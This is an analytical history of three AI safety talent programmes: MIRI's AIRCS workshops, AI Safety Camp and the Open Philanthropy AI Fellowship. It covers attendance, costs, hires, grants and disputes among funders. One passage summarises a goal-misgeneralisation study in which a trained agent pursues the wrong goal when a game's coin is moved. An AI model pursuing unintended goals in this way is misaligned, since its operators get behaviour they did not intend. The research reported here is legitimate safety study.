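By the end of 2018, one participant, Ben Weinstein-Raun, had joined MIRI full time. He had been a software engineer at Cruise Automation, a self-driving car company. Another four participants had taken internships at MIRI, several had joined other safety organisations, and about ten had good prospects of joining MIRI within a year.

CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) gives the clearest count of participants who moved into AI safety work. Since February 2018, eight had found new full-time jobs in the field, and roughly half of them said AIRCS had played a substantial part in the move. Several more had gone into internships.

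The organisers had held at most 14 workshops by then, because two of the eight in 2019 came later, one in October and one that CFAR's *December Newsletter* announced for December. That makes about 200 places. On the gross count, about 4% of places had led to a full-time job, and about 2% to a job for which the person gave AIRCS substantial credit. Some participants had attended only a few months earlier, so the final figures are probably higher.

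The 2% is as close as the organisers came to a counterfactual count, but a workshop can play a substantial part in a career change that would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours discovered the same problem with its own best cases when Open Philanthropy questioned the people involved. The risk of overcounting is greater for AIRCS because anyone who had applied to MIRI already wanted to work on the problem, and MIRI could have made a good candidate an offer after an ordinary interview.

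MIRI probably hired at most six of the ten people with good prospects. Its research staff had grown by three between the end of 2017 and the 2018 review. By the end of 2019, MIRI put the growth since 2017 at eight, with a ninth person due to start in February 2020. Unless departures offset some hires, only six people joined after the 2018 review by any route.

MIRI said that its hires and trial employees typically came from AIRCS. Its research team was about to reach 20 people, so four or five good hires would have been a large share of it. Eight jobs in 18 months was a modest gain for the field as a whole, though the field had been tiny in 2016.

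### Costs and donors

MIRI expanded the series because donors had given it more than it expected in 2017. It spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, nearly $1 million above its original projection. About $170,000 of the extra money went on internships and $54,000 on grants for people retraining in AI safety. Most of the other extra spending on programmes went to AIRCS, but MIRI didn't say how much. CFAR's staff time and the house were additional costs.

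Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019. The grant was for general support, and workshops for computer scientists were only one of several planned activities, so it isn't evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of AIRCS in particular. Two individual donors were more explicit. One, who published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations for other donors, thought the workshops seemed very valuable because the field had too few ways in for technically talented people. The other gave to CFAR because nearly everything it did was meant to influence people likely to affect AI, and saw little reason to distinguish AIRCS from its other workshops. Both donors were judging whether this kind of work was sensible, much as Muehlhauser had in his history of older fields, and their opinions don't help to estimate how many careers AIRCS changed.

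Neither MIRI nor CFAR seems to have published the number of different people who attended, the number of applicants, the cost of the series or a list of the resulting hires. There was also no comparison with applicants who didn't get a place. In *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, Telleen-Lawton (2019) promised that a colleague would soon write about CFAR's metrics.

### Arthur Milchior's job interview

Milchior was a French computer scientist who had done postdoctoral research in logic and automata theory. He had asked 80,000 Hours for coaching, but it had told him it couldn't help. In February 2019 he saw a post by Shlegeris that encouraged software engineers in effective altruism to apply to MIRI. He took an online quiz and had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, who then invited him to AIRCS. MIRI also paid him generously for a two-day programming test.

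At the workshop he had to be open about himself in front of people who might employ him. When staff asked for a personal problem to work on, his biggest was that he needed a salary, and the person teaching him to solve it might have a say in whether he got that salary. He also had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop before he knew the result of his application. A MIRI employee told him to treat the event as a chance to socialise and perhaps make contacts, not as an interview. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris told him that MIRI didn't want to go ahead for now.

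On a trip to the beach, Milchior had told Shlegeris how awkward this was. He said the workshop would be easier if he already knew he wouldn't get the internship, and quickly added that he wasn't asking. He later admitted that this was dishonest, because he did want to know but thought asking would hurt his chances.

Shlegeris replied publicly after showing Milchior a draft. He confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. His best guess beforehand was that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit straight away, but that he was a good programmer and seemed worth the gamble. Shlegeris said he tried to be as open as possible with applicants and believed he had warned them about the awkwardness. "I wish I knew how to do it better," he wrote. Milchior answered that he would have liked to hear Shlegeris's best guess before flying to California.

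Salamon said that recruitment for MIRI was only part of AIRCS and that she hoped people would go on to many kinds of safety work. She thanked Milchior for describing what had distressed him and said that staff kept making small changes in response to feedback. She also corrected his claim that she had given participants a rule against discussing AI safety with people who hadn't asked about it, saying she had only meant to describe her own habit.

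Milchior had also misunderstood a speaker who had tried to simulate a worm's nervous system. The speaker denied being glad that the project had failed, and Milchior was alarmed at how much he had got wrong. He was also writing as a rejected candidate, although he had tried to write as much as he could before he heard from MIRI. But his account and Shlegeris's agree on the main point, that he was being assessed for a job while taking part in exercises that depended on candour.

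Milchior told the staff he doubted that AI was as dangerous as they believed. Some replied that progress was fast or that fewer than ten breakthroughs remained. After a session on double crux, a technique for finding the source of a disagreement, he worked out that they disagreed because he was much more pessimistic about the future of scientific research. But another staff member told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks, and he had gathered that MIRI wanted its employees to understand them. A candidate who cared more about the job could have kept quiet about such doubts, leaving the staff unaware of them.

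The teaching had mixed results. Some participants could cite safety papers from memory, while others had come out of curiosity. Milchior left without knowing what someone like him could do about alignment, or why MIRI wanted programmers. When he asked, a staff member suggested reading an online forum and posting any ideas he had. A participant in the 2016 trial, which had no connection with hiring at MIRI, had been just as confused, so recruitment can't fully explain the confusion. But Milchior found his conversations with Kmett very interesting, and the worm researcher, who had needed an expert in Milchior's exact subject, wrote that he had greatly enjoyed meeting him.

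MIRI could learn things about a candidate from four days of conversation that it couldn't learn from a coding test, and it did hire people this way. The arrangement was hardest on the candidates. Another commenter thought that most people at such events had a very good time and worried about this less than Milchior did. That may well be true of those who hadn't applied for a job. MIRI could have reduced the problem by making its hiring decision before the workshop or by leaving the candidate's instructors out of that decision, but then it would have lost much of what it learned there.

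### Why the workshops stopped

MIRI planned ten workshops for 2020, two more than the year before. It held the last workshops in late 2019 and early 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 most of its staff moved to more rural areas or worked remotely, and flying participants to a shared house was no longer practical.

By the end of that year, MIRI also had much less reason to recruit. MIRI (2020) told supporters that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI had wanted so many engineers for that research, and some of the staff who did it were leaving. The update didn't mention AIRCS, and MIRI never gave a specific reason for not bringing it back. The pandemic explains why the workshops stopped, and the change of research plans probably explains why they didn't resume. Money was probably not the obstacle, since Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million in 2020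 and MIRI was not holding its usual winter fundraiser. As of 2023, MIRI was not actively planning more workshops, though it left open the possibility.

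## AI Safety Camp

Volunteers started AI Safety Camp in 2018 for people who were already interested in AI risk and wanted to try research, but had nobody to do it with. AIRCS was aimed at programmers who might become interested. The pandemic stopped AIRCS in 2020, but the Camp moved online and was still raising money for new editions in 2026.

### How volunteers started it

Linda Linsefors, a physicist who had been studying AI safety online for about a year, went to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017 to look for people to work with. She came up with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to try research together. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student, overheard her talking about it and wanted to help. Linsefors also met Remmelt Ellen, who has since helped with nearly every edition of the camp. The core team formed within a week and planned the event over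 video calls.

*AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), the organisers' proposal, was designed around a shortage of experts who could supervise newcomers. Participants would do most of the work in teams and ask for advice only when choosing a question and when finishing a paper. Each stage would take an adviser one or two sessions of several hours. The organisers admitted that such short projects would mostly extend published work in small steps, but accepted this because participants could try riskier ideas later, once they were researchers.

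The Camp had no teachers, and its organisers did not want to persuade anybody that AI was dangerous. They considered converting researchers from neighbouring fields a very different project that would combine poorly with the Camp.

The organisers planned a small trial in Gran Canaria in April 2018 and a full camp in July. But about 30 people applied for the trial, most with good applications, and the apartment had room for only 12. The organisers booked a whole hostel instead and held the full camp three months early. Most of the organisers were too exhausted to lead another camp, so some participants organised the next one, near Prague, with the Czech effective altruism association.

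### How an edition ran

For the Gran Canaria camp, the organisers invited every applicant to an interview and accepted people on condition that they found a team, which left them unsure whether they had a place. Participants then said which topics they wanted to work on, and the organisers held calls to form five teams around the most popular ones.

The teams prepared online for about six weeks. Some divided up the reading, while others wrote a research proposal and got comments from established safety researchers. Advice was harder to get than the organisers had hoped. Many senior researchers replied slowly, and the organisers couldn't tell which specialists to ask until the teams had chosen their topics, when an answer might come too late. For the Prague camp, AI Safety Camp advertised seven weeks of online preparation in groups of three to five, then ten days in person, all free.

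In Gran Canaria, teams worked for two days and presented their ideas on the fourth day. On the fifth and sixth days, they had sessions to resolve whatever was holding them back. A few participants found these surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up time that teams wanted for research. After a day off, the teams worked until the final presentations on the tenth day. Each team wrote a short summary of its results, and some later produced a paper, a blog post or software.

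### The first six editions

These are the organisers' figures, from AI Safety Camp. The budget for Gran Canaria is the amount they raised.

| Edition | Date and place | Applicants | Participants | Budget | Spent | Spent per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018, Gran Canaria | 31 | 20 | €13,705 | €11,572 | €579 |
| 2 | October 2018, near Prague | 57 | 27 | €14,805 | €14,762 | €547 |
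| 3 | April–May 2019, Madrid | 69 | 28 | €18,900 | about €20,986 | €750 |
| 4 | May 2020, online | 36 | 24 | $40,253 | $11,162 | $465 |
| 5 | January–May 2021, online | 39 | 22 | $13,433 | $10,191 | $463 |
| 6 | January–June 2022, online | 229 | 45 | $9,039 | $3,013 | $67 |

The organisers had raised about $40,000 to hold the fourth edition in Toronto. Holding it online instead cost so much less that the leftover money paid for the entire fifth edition. The figure of $67 a head for the sixth is misleading because it covers only operating costs, not pay for organisers or participants. The Camp had received $85,000 for that edition and a small residential retreat afterwards.

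The fourth edition still lasted ten days but took place over video. From the fifth onwards, the Camp spread the work over four or five months, so people could take part alongside a job or a degree. The main drawback was less contact between teams. Participants in the fourth edition rated how likely they were to contact a teammate for help at 4.33 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.28 for someone on another team. By the sixth edition, the averages were 4.21 and 2.74.

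Overall satisfaction with the camp fell from 4.46 in Madrid to 3.83 in the first online edition, then recovered to 4.16, although the organisers changed the wording of the question after Madrid. Ellen has called the Madrid camp and the fourth edition the two weakest. He was burned out during the Madrid camp, and the pandemic forced the fourth edition online at short notice, so haste may have lowered its score as much as the online format did.

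The sixth edition drew nearly as many applicants as the first five combined. The two previous editions were also online and attracted fewer people than Madrid, so the online format can't be the whole reason. Mentors chose the topics for the sixth edition, and their names may have attracted applicants. Participants' average rating for mentoring and feedback also rose, from 3.58 to 4.11, but only 19 of the 45 participants returned the feedback form, compared with all 20 in Gran Canaria.

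### What the teams produced

The organisers set two targets in 2018. Within six months of the camp, they wanted at least three draft papers that other researchers considered promising. Within a year, they wanted at least three participants to have funding or a research job in the field.

The organisers met the second target in less than a month, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed to fund one of the teams. However, many participants were already junior researchers or had decided on this career. Linsefors counted at least two who had changed their plans because of the camp, and another eight who felt more motivated or more confident about research. The organisers probably missed the first target. The only paper listed from that camp, on reinforcement learning in situations where other agents can predict what the learner will do, came out in December 2020, more than two years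 after the camp. It received a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

AI Safety Camp keeps a public list of its teams' work and asks people to add to it. The list has 46 entries for the first six editions: 32 blog posts (counting one video), eight pieces of software and six papers. The organisers counted 55 teams in those editions, and roughly half of them appear in the list. Some of the missing teams did produce something, including the one that Christiano funded.

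The organisers' own notes make clear that some entries owe little to the Camp. Only about a quarter of the work on one post took place at the first camp. Another post was by a researcher who was busy with other things during the Prague retreat. It probably drew only a little on the work done there, although he credited one of the camp's teams with part of it. Adam Shimi, who wrote a long series on what it means for an AI system to have a goal, was working on that question before he applied to the fourth camp. Ellen thought he would probably have written about as much anyway. But Shimi carried on with two teammates after the camp ended, and he might not have found them without it.

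The best-known project came from the fifth edition. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau and James Le, working with Lee Sharkey, studied systems that keep their skills in unfamiliar surroundings but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, they trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They described their first results in two blog posts, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about the project. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* later appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Safety researchers now usually call this problem "goal misgeneralisation".

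A team at the Prague camp had less success. Zera Alexander, Andrew Schreiber and Fabian Steuer wrote software for feature visualisation, which makes pictures of what the parts of a neural network respond to. They wanted to use it on systems trained by reinforcement learning. They reached the third and final round of a grant application to the Centre for Effective Altruism but didn't get the money. The organisers list nothing further from the project. Steuer helped to organise the Madrid camp the following spring and joined a team there that was trying to visualise what reinforcement learning systems attend to.

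### Where alumni went

In an appeal to fund its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp listed the positions alumni had gone on to hold. The list has at least 57 entries: 29 jobs, at least 16 founders of organisations, and 12 internships, research scholarships and contracts. The employers include DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Redwood Research, a safety research group. These figures cover every edition up to then, so they include people who joined the camp long after 2021.

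The organisers compiled their list of alumni positions from LinkedIn profiles and what people told them, and described it as "just the positions we know about". They overlooked some alumni at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, until one of them wrote in. The list leaves out PhD students and independent researchers. It counts positions rather than people, so someone who did an internship and then took a job may appear twice. There is no matching list of alumni who tried research and left the field. The list includes a job at OpenAI, though the organisers consider positions there harmful on balance.

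Some alumni give the Camp most of the credit for their careers. Ariel Gil, whose organisation, AI Standards Lab, began as a Camp project, guessed that without the Camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. A member of a sixth-edition team that studied why neural networks develop separate parts said that the Camp got them into AI safety and that no other formal programme could have done so. This person later gave the Camp €5,000. Such accounts are better evidence than a list of jobs because they address what would have happened without the Camp, but they come from people who stayed in the field and were grateful enough to write about it.

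### Grants to former teams

Projects that began at the Camp later raised about $1.4 million, by the organisers' count. Teams from the first six editions raised about $459,000 of this. More than half of that, $240,000 across four grants, went to a team from the Madrid camp that built mathematical models of cooperation. Ellen thought Madrid was one of the two weakest editions, so a poorly run camp could still start a project that funders continued to fund.

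The next largest sum was $125,000, which the Long-Term Future Fund gave to the team working on separate parts of neural networks. The organisers had no record of this grant until a team member told them. The fund's other grants to teams from these editions were $26,000 for work on systems with several objectives, $10,000 for work on language models as research tools, $5,000 for a survey about AI risk, and $3,000 for work on cautious agents that ask for help.

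The smallest of these, $3,273 to David Reber, appears in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on its latest grants. The fund paid it while the fifth edition was still under way. In the same round, it gave Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists a $10,000 grant to Joar Skalse, from the first camp. The Camp's list of grants covers projects, so it leaves out the awards to Shimi and Skalse.

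A grant shows that a funder thought the next stage of someone's work was worth funding, but not that the Camp was decisive. In Shimi's case, the fund's managers were impressed by his doctorate, his writing and his weekly meetings with a MIRI researcher, and hoped he would find a permanent post.

### Early doubts among funders

The Long-Term Future Fund also supported the Camp directly, giving $25,000 in 2019 for the Madrid camp, roughly the amount the organisers raised for it. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, explained his reasons in the Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Former participants had told him broadly good things, the camp seemed to encourage rigorous technical work, and Europe had few other openings for people interested in alignment. The camp was also cheap, so he thought it was a good bet, but he wasn't sure he had seen any significant results from the earlier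 camps.

Habryka worried most about conflict between participants. Linsefors had reported that everyone got along very well in Gran Canaria, but the reviews Habryka read suggested that conflict at past camps had badly affected many people. He also worried that a weak camp could do lasting damage if it became the centre of alignment research in Europe. A grantmaker at the Centre for Effective Altruism added that exceptionally talented people might think less of the field if they found the other participants much weaker.

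In 2021 the fund gave another $85,000 for a camp with online and in-person parts. The in-person part took place near Prague in October 2022, with 11 invited participants. It cost about $2,000 per person, even though the organisers didn't pay the stipends they had promised. Some of the Camp's money had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders gave heavily to effective altruism causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the organisers set aside $255,000 in case they had to return the money.

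In 2023 they froze a year's pay for three staff. Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition, from January to April 2024, without salaries.

### The appeal of 2024

AI Safety Camp was running out of money, so it asked the public for at least $28,000 and warned that it might otherwise stop indefinitely. The appeal started an argument about whether the Camp was still worth funding.

One critic thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing to fund the Camp. The critic thought that the Camp used to be good, but that MATS, a full-time programme in which established researchers mentor newcomers, had overtaken it and was likely to attract the best applicants. Linsefors replied that the two programmes had different aims. She said that after MATS had made its selections, dozens of people able to mentor and hundreds worth mentoring remained, some of whom couldn't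 leave a job or a degree to take part full time. Some people also went from the Camp to MATS, which she took as a sign that the Camp found talent that MATS did not yet recognise.

Her argument is strongest for people who need a part-time or remote start. It's weaker for people who narrowly miss a place on a more selective programme, because it depends on how many of them go on to do useful research, which the Camp's records can't show.

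A participant in the 2021–22 edition who had also been through MATS agreed with parts of both views. The Camp had influenced their decision to go further into AI safety, but it had mattered less to them than MATS, and they thought it had less impact overall. They still supported funding it because it was perhaps 50 times cheaper. That ratio depends heavily on which costs are counted. The organisers budgeted $313,000, including salaries and stipends, for a normal online edition of about 160 people, or nearly $2,000 each. MATS would have to cost almost $100,000 per person to be 50 times more expensive than that. A bare-bones edition, with no stipends and little support during the projects, would cost $58,000, or around $360 each for the same number of people.

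The quality of the research was harder to judge. Ellen believed that nobody could make artificial general intelligence safe, and had promoted a collaborator's arguments for this view. Christiano said most scientists would probably dismiss those arguments, and a critic asked whether Ellen could tell good research from bad. Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible, so for the ninth edition she and Ellen split the projects into two streams, one for efforts to stop or restrict AI development and one for everything else, and each selected projects for one stream. They turned down a third of the proposals for the first stream and a fifth of the rest, and said they had too little time to be as selective as they wanted. Someone who evaluated applications for two of the Camp's past funders told them he had been too busy to look at the projects properly, but guessed that most of them didn't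 interest him much.

Critics and supporters also disagreed about what the small number of papers meant. One supporter pointed out that the Camp had never produced many, so the number was no sign of decline. The project list supports this, as it includes only six papers from the first six editions. Ellen said the Camp existed to let people learn by doing and had never aimed for prestigious journals. That is a reasonable aim for a training programme, but it means funders cannot judge the quality of the training by whether it produces papers.

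Open Philanthropy had not supported the Camp. Ellen thought the Camp didn't fit its grant programmes, which favoured university courses and unusually promising people, and he acknowledged that his public attacks on Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped. Open Philanthropy did later give $200,000 to a policy project that had started in the Camp's eighth edition.

### The Camp in 2025 and 2026

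The appeal narrowly succeeded. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reported that the ninth edition had been the largest so far, with 159 participants and only two staff, and that donors had given enough to pay both staff for one more edition.

More than 400 people applied to join teams in the tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025. According to AI Safety Camp (2025), one team tested whether language models could work out the laws of an invented world by forming and checking hypotheses, and another handed out leaflets about AI risk in San Francisco. One commenter thought that this breadth made the Camp harder to fund, and suggested letting donors fund only research or only campaigning. The organisers replied that more than half of their work was communication and logistics that every team needed, and that separate funds could set the teams against each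 other.

By the time they were seeking funding for the 11th edition, the organisers of AI Safety Camp no longer claimed that it was newcomers' only way to get started. They accepted that the field now had a greater shortage of money for salaries and of people who could manage organisations, but argued that keeping the Camp going cost less than rebuilding it later. With $15,000, they would support ten projects without running a full edition. With $40,000, they would run a full edition with 25 projects, and with $300,000 they could pay stipends and take 40 projects.

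The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, awarded AI Safety Camp $200,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*. Of this, $110,000 was a pledge to match other donations. The 11th edition went ahead, and in early 2026 the Camp was raising money for a 12th, with the fund matching donations until the end of March.

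## The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

Between 2018 and 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded the Fellowship to 30 PhD students in machine learning and let them research whatever they thought best. It cost about $229,000 per fellow, more than AI Safety Camp's operating expenses for its first six editions combined. The Camp spent a few hundred euros or dollars per person on most of its early editions. Some fellows went on to work on AI safety, while others went to companies such as OpenAI to build more capable systems.

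### What fellows received

Open Philanthropy paid each fellow's tuition and fees, plus a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research each year. Rutgers GradFund, a university service that helps students find funding, listed these terms for the round that closed in October 2019. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) gave the same terms a year later and added that full-time students in any country could apply. Support lasted until the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) listed the same sums for up to five years, with a chance of renewal after that.

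The stipend and research money come to $250,000 over five years, before tuition. The average award was smaller, so the typical fellow can't have received the full five years. Aditi Raghunathan, for example, was in the second year of a doctorate at Stanford when she won a place in 2018, which left three years for Open Philanthropy to pay for.

Bergal also invited applications from students who already had funding but liked the programme's mission and community. These students could have done a doctorate without Open Philanthropy's money, and many other fellows probably could have too, since strong PhD students in machine learning can usually find other funding. Lydia Liu of the 2019 class already held a fellowship from Microsoft, and Clare Lyle of the 2020 class was at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. If the Fellowship changed what these people did, it probably did so by giving them more freedom,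 prestige or contact with people who worried about AI risk.

Open Philanthropy said it looked for four things in a fellow: a very good academic record, a command of the technical material, careful thinking, and an interest in building their research around what AI could do to the world on a large scale and over the long run. The first three criteria would suit almost any scholarship. A student with no record of safety research could meet the fourth, since it concerned interest. The 2020 call was open to any research topic within AI.

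Open Philanthropy gave fellows what it called a "broad mandate", asking them to work out which kinds of research were most valuable, discuss this with like-minded students and professors, and act on their conclusions. It planned to bring them together once or twice a year to learn about each other's work and meet other researchers with the same interests. This was much less direction than participants got at AIRCS, where staff ran sessions all day, or even at the Camp, where people joined a team with a safety project.

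### Thirty fellows from more than 1,100 applications

The acceptance rates and costs per fellow in this table follow from the figures that Open Philanthropy published for each class.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Total award | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
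| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | 1.3% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | 30 | more than 1,132 | 2.7% | $6,870,000 | $229,000 |

(The true rates for the first three classes are slightly lower, because Open Philanthropy gave only a minimum number of applicants. Anyone who applied twice also counts twice in the total.)

The dollar amounts are estimates because they depended on future tuition and exchange rates. Open Philanthropy also made a mistake in the 2021 figures, writing that it was supporting four students but listing five. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $1.3 million for five fellows. The simplest explanation is that a fifth student joined late and Open Philanthropy added the name without updating the rest, since $1 million for four students and $1.3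 million for five both come to roughly $250,000 each. Using the $1.3 million figure raises the average for all 30 fellows to $239,000.

The 2018 total is also uncertain. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives $1,135,000, and the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* gives about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy's higher number may be a later revision, but the difference has little effect on the average.

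The number of applicants more than doubled in 2020, but Open Philanthropy chose its smallest class in 2021, when it had the most applicants. If it had accepted the same share of applicants as in 2020, it would have had ten fellows. It didn't explain the drop. Its staff may have found fewer people they thought good enough, in which case more publicity would not have produced many more fellows.

Twenty-five of the 30 fellows were at four universities: nine at Stanford, eight at Berkeley, and four each at MIT and Oxford. Carnegie Mellon had two, and Toronto, New York University and ETH Zurich had one each. Moritz Hardt, a Berkeley professor, advised or co-advised four of the fellows. These students were already close to the centre of the machine learning profession, where Karnofsky had wanted more people to think about risk.

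### What they worked on when they were chosen

Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each fellow, usually with a sentence or two about their research. The next table sorts the fellows by those descriptions. The middle column includes anyone whose research fits the broad definition of AI safety, and the last includes only those who described their work as aligning AI systems with human values or measuring how aligned they are.

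| Class | Fellows | Broad definition | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 19 | 3 |

The three in the last column are Smitha Milli, Dan Hendrycks and Collin Burns. Milli studied how a system could learn what a user wants when the user doesn't behave rationally.

The figure of 19 is generous and includes some borderline cases. One is Siddharth Karamcheti, who wanted to build agents that understand language and "act safely in different environments", though language was his main subject. Another is Ethan Perez, who didn't use the word "safety". He wanted to train systems to answer questions that people can't answer themselves, which requires a method other than ordinary supervised learning, where a system learns from examples that people have already answered correctly. Checking a system's work on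 problems too hard for its supervisors has since become a major part of alignment research, but a reader in 2020 could have taken Perez's description as a plan to make AI more capable.

The remaining 11 had varied interests. Open Philanthropy described Cody Coleman's aim as making state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce, and Stanislav Fort was using machine learning in fields such as X-ray astrophysics. Jared Quincy Davis, in the 2021 class, hoped that advances in AI would speed up technological progress in general.

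Almost two-thirds of the fellows already did research that the broad definition would include. Finding the same share years later would not be evidence that the Fellowship had changed anything.

### The 2018 class since then

Six of the seven fellows from 2018 have a later job that is easy to establish, from their own websites or their employers'.

Raghunathan is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. She entered the Fellowship wanting to make machine learning systems provably reliable, especially against adversaries, and she still works on reliability. In her talk *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale* (Raghunathan, 2026), she described a way to predict how accurate a model will be in unfamiliar conditions without labelled data from those conditions. She also presented a training method that separates what a model has memorised from what it has learned in general,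 so that developers can later remove the memorised part. But another part of the talk was about making models more creative at tasks like scientific discovery, which is closer to making them more capable.

Raghunathan fits the broad definition and might fit the strict one, depending on which risks she mainly has in mind. Her career is less helpful for estimating the Fellowship's effect, because she was already doing this kind of research and Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* lists a Google PhD fellowship among her other awards.

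Felix Berkenkamp has also stayed close to his original subject. As a student in Zurich, he wanted robots to learn by trial and error without doing anything dangerous. Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp* lists him as a research scientist interested in the same problem, known as safe exploration. This is safety work in the broad sense, but an engineer might want to keep a robot from damaging itself or its surroundings without ever thinking about losing control of advanced AI.

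Chris Maddison, a founding member of DeepMind's AlphaGo project, was already a research scientist at DeepMind when he became a fellow. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. He says he aims to understand how abilities emerge in AI systems from their training data, and to build systems for medicine and biology that need less data. His main work falls outside both definitions.

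Jon Gauthier does research on language and the brain at the University of California, San Francisco. When he won the award, he wrote that he and Open Philanthropy would collaborate on more interpretable and robust systems for understanding language, and on discussion of AI's short- and long-term risks. He did some of this. In 2023 he and six other researchers published a study of how language models judge whether a sentence is acceptable. They found that when the preceding text had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence, the models' judgments were more accurate if that text was acceptable and less accurate if it was not. A count of where fellows ended up leaves out work like this, which a fellow did as a student or soon after, before concentrating on another subject.

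The other two went to OpenAI. Michael Janner entered the Fellowship hoping to make machines solve problems as flexibly as people do. He describes his work at OpenAI as language modelling, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. Noam Brown had already built Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, as a student at Carnegie Mellon. He later became one of the main researchers behind o1, the OpenAI model that Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* credits with starting an era of "test-time" scaling.

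Test-time scaling means letting a model do more computation when it answers a question, instead of only making it larger or training it for longer. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) explained that training had become very expensive, but an ordinary ChatGPT answer without reasoning still cost less than a penny, so there was plenty of room to spend more on each answer. He introduced the idea with his own history in poker. In 2015, his group's earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. His career since then has followed quite directly from his work before the Fellowship.

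None of these six clearly fits the strict definition, and two fit the broad one. Ruth Fong, the seventh fellow, was studying how to understand and explain the inner workings of neural networks. If she has continued with that, three of the seven fellows fit the broad definition, the same three who fit it when Open Philanthropy chose them.

### Hendrycks, Perez, Gomez and Choi

The later classes include the fellows best known in AI safety. Hendrycks was a second-year student at Berkeley in 2020 and was already trying to identify what safe AI would require. He tested how models behaved in situations unlike their training and designed tests of whether they shared human values. He later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Perez went to Anthropic, an AI company, to do safety research. Both fit the strict definition. Hendrycks would very likely have worked on safety without the award,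 because that was already the purpose of his research. The Fellowship is more likely to have influenced Perez's direction, but he was working on a closely related question before he got it.

Aidan Gomez, in the 2019 class, had already helped invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. In its biography of him, Open Philanthropy described him as looking for ways to scale networks "towards trillions of parameters", the adjustable numbers a network learns in training, and as taking a "humanist stance" on the risks of machine learning. He co-founded Cohere, a company that builds language models, in the year he received the award.

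Dami Choi, a 2020 fellow at Toronto, wanted to make neural network training faster, more reliable and more interpretable. One of her supervisors was Maddison, the 2018 fellow, who says Choi now works at Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for understanding AI systems.

| Later main work | Fellows |
|---|---|
| AI safety on the strict definition | Hendrycks, Perez |
| Other work within the broad definition | Raghunathan, Berkenkamp, Choi |
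| Building AI systems at companies | Brown, Janner, Gomez |
| Other research | Maddison, Gauthier |

These ten people aren't a fair sample, because four of them were included for being well known or easy to find. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published outcomes for all 30 fellows. If we assume nothing about the other 20, the strict count could be from 2 to 22 and the broad count from 5 to 25. The likely figures are well inside those limits, but we can't reliably estimate the programme's success rate from these ten careers. Even a complete list would give only a gross count, which would include fellows who would have done the same work without the fellowship.

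### What Open Philanthropy wanted

The strict count is a good measure of success if Open Philanthropy wanted to produce safety researchers, and there is some reason to think it did. It paid for the Fellowship from its budget for reducing risks from advanced AI and chose people interested in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research. Dewey, who handled the grants for the first four classes, had wanted a profession of safety researchers to exist before transformative AI arrived.

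In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic had cited the fellows as an example of early-career AI safety researchers whom funders were willing to support. Catherine Olsson, who handled the 2020 grants with Dewey, replied that they were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". The critic accepted this and concluded that Open Philanthropy must have had quite a different reason for paying them.

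Olsson said she wasn't giving the full case for the programme, so her comment shouldn't be treated as a statement of its purpose. But it fits the fellows' biographies and the freedom they had. Open Philanthropy may have wanted excellent researchers to take the long-term effects of AI seriously, wherever they ended up working. If so, a professor who works on medicine but encourages students to take up safety could be a success, as could an engineer at OpenAI who argues for more caution.

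Maddison's group is one example of how this could work. Dewey had argued that students need professors willing to supervise the subject, and within a few years Maddison had gone from being a fellow to supervising one. Of the six former PhD students on his website, two work at Transluce. The others went to Huawei, Isomorphic Labs (which uses AI to discover drugs) and two companies that build AI models. But Choi also had another supervisor, David Duvenaud, whom the forum post had listed as a professor with some interest in safety. It is hard to tell how much Maddison influenced her later career, and even harder to tell how much of his influence was due to Open Philanthropy.

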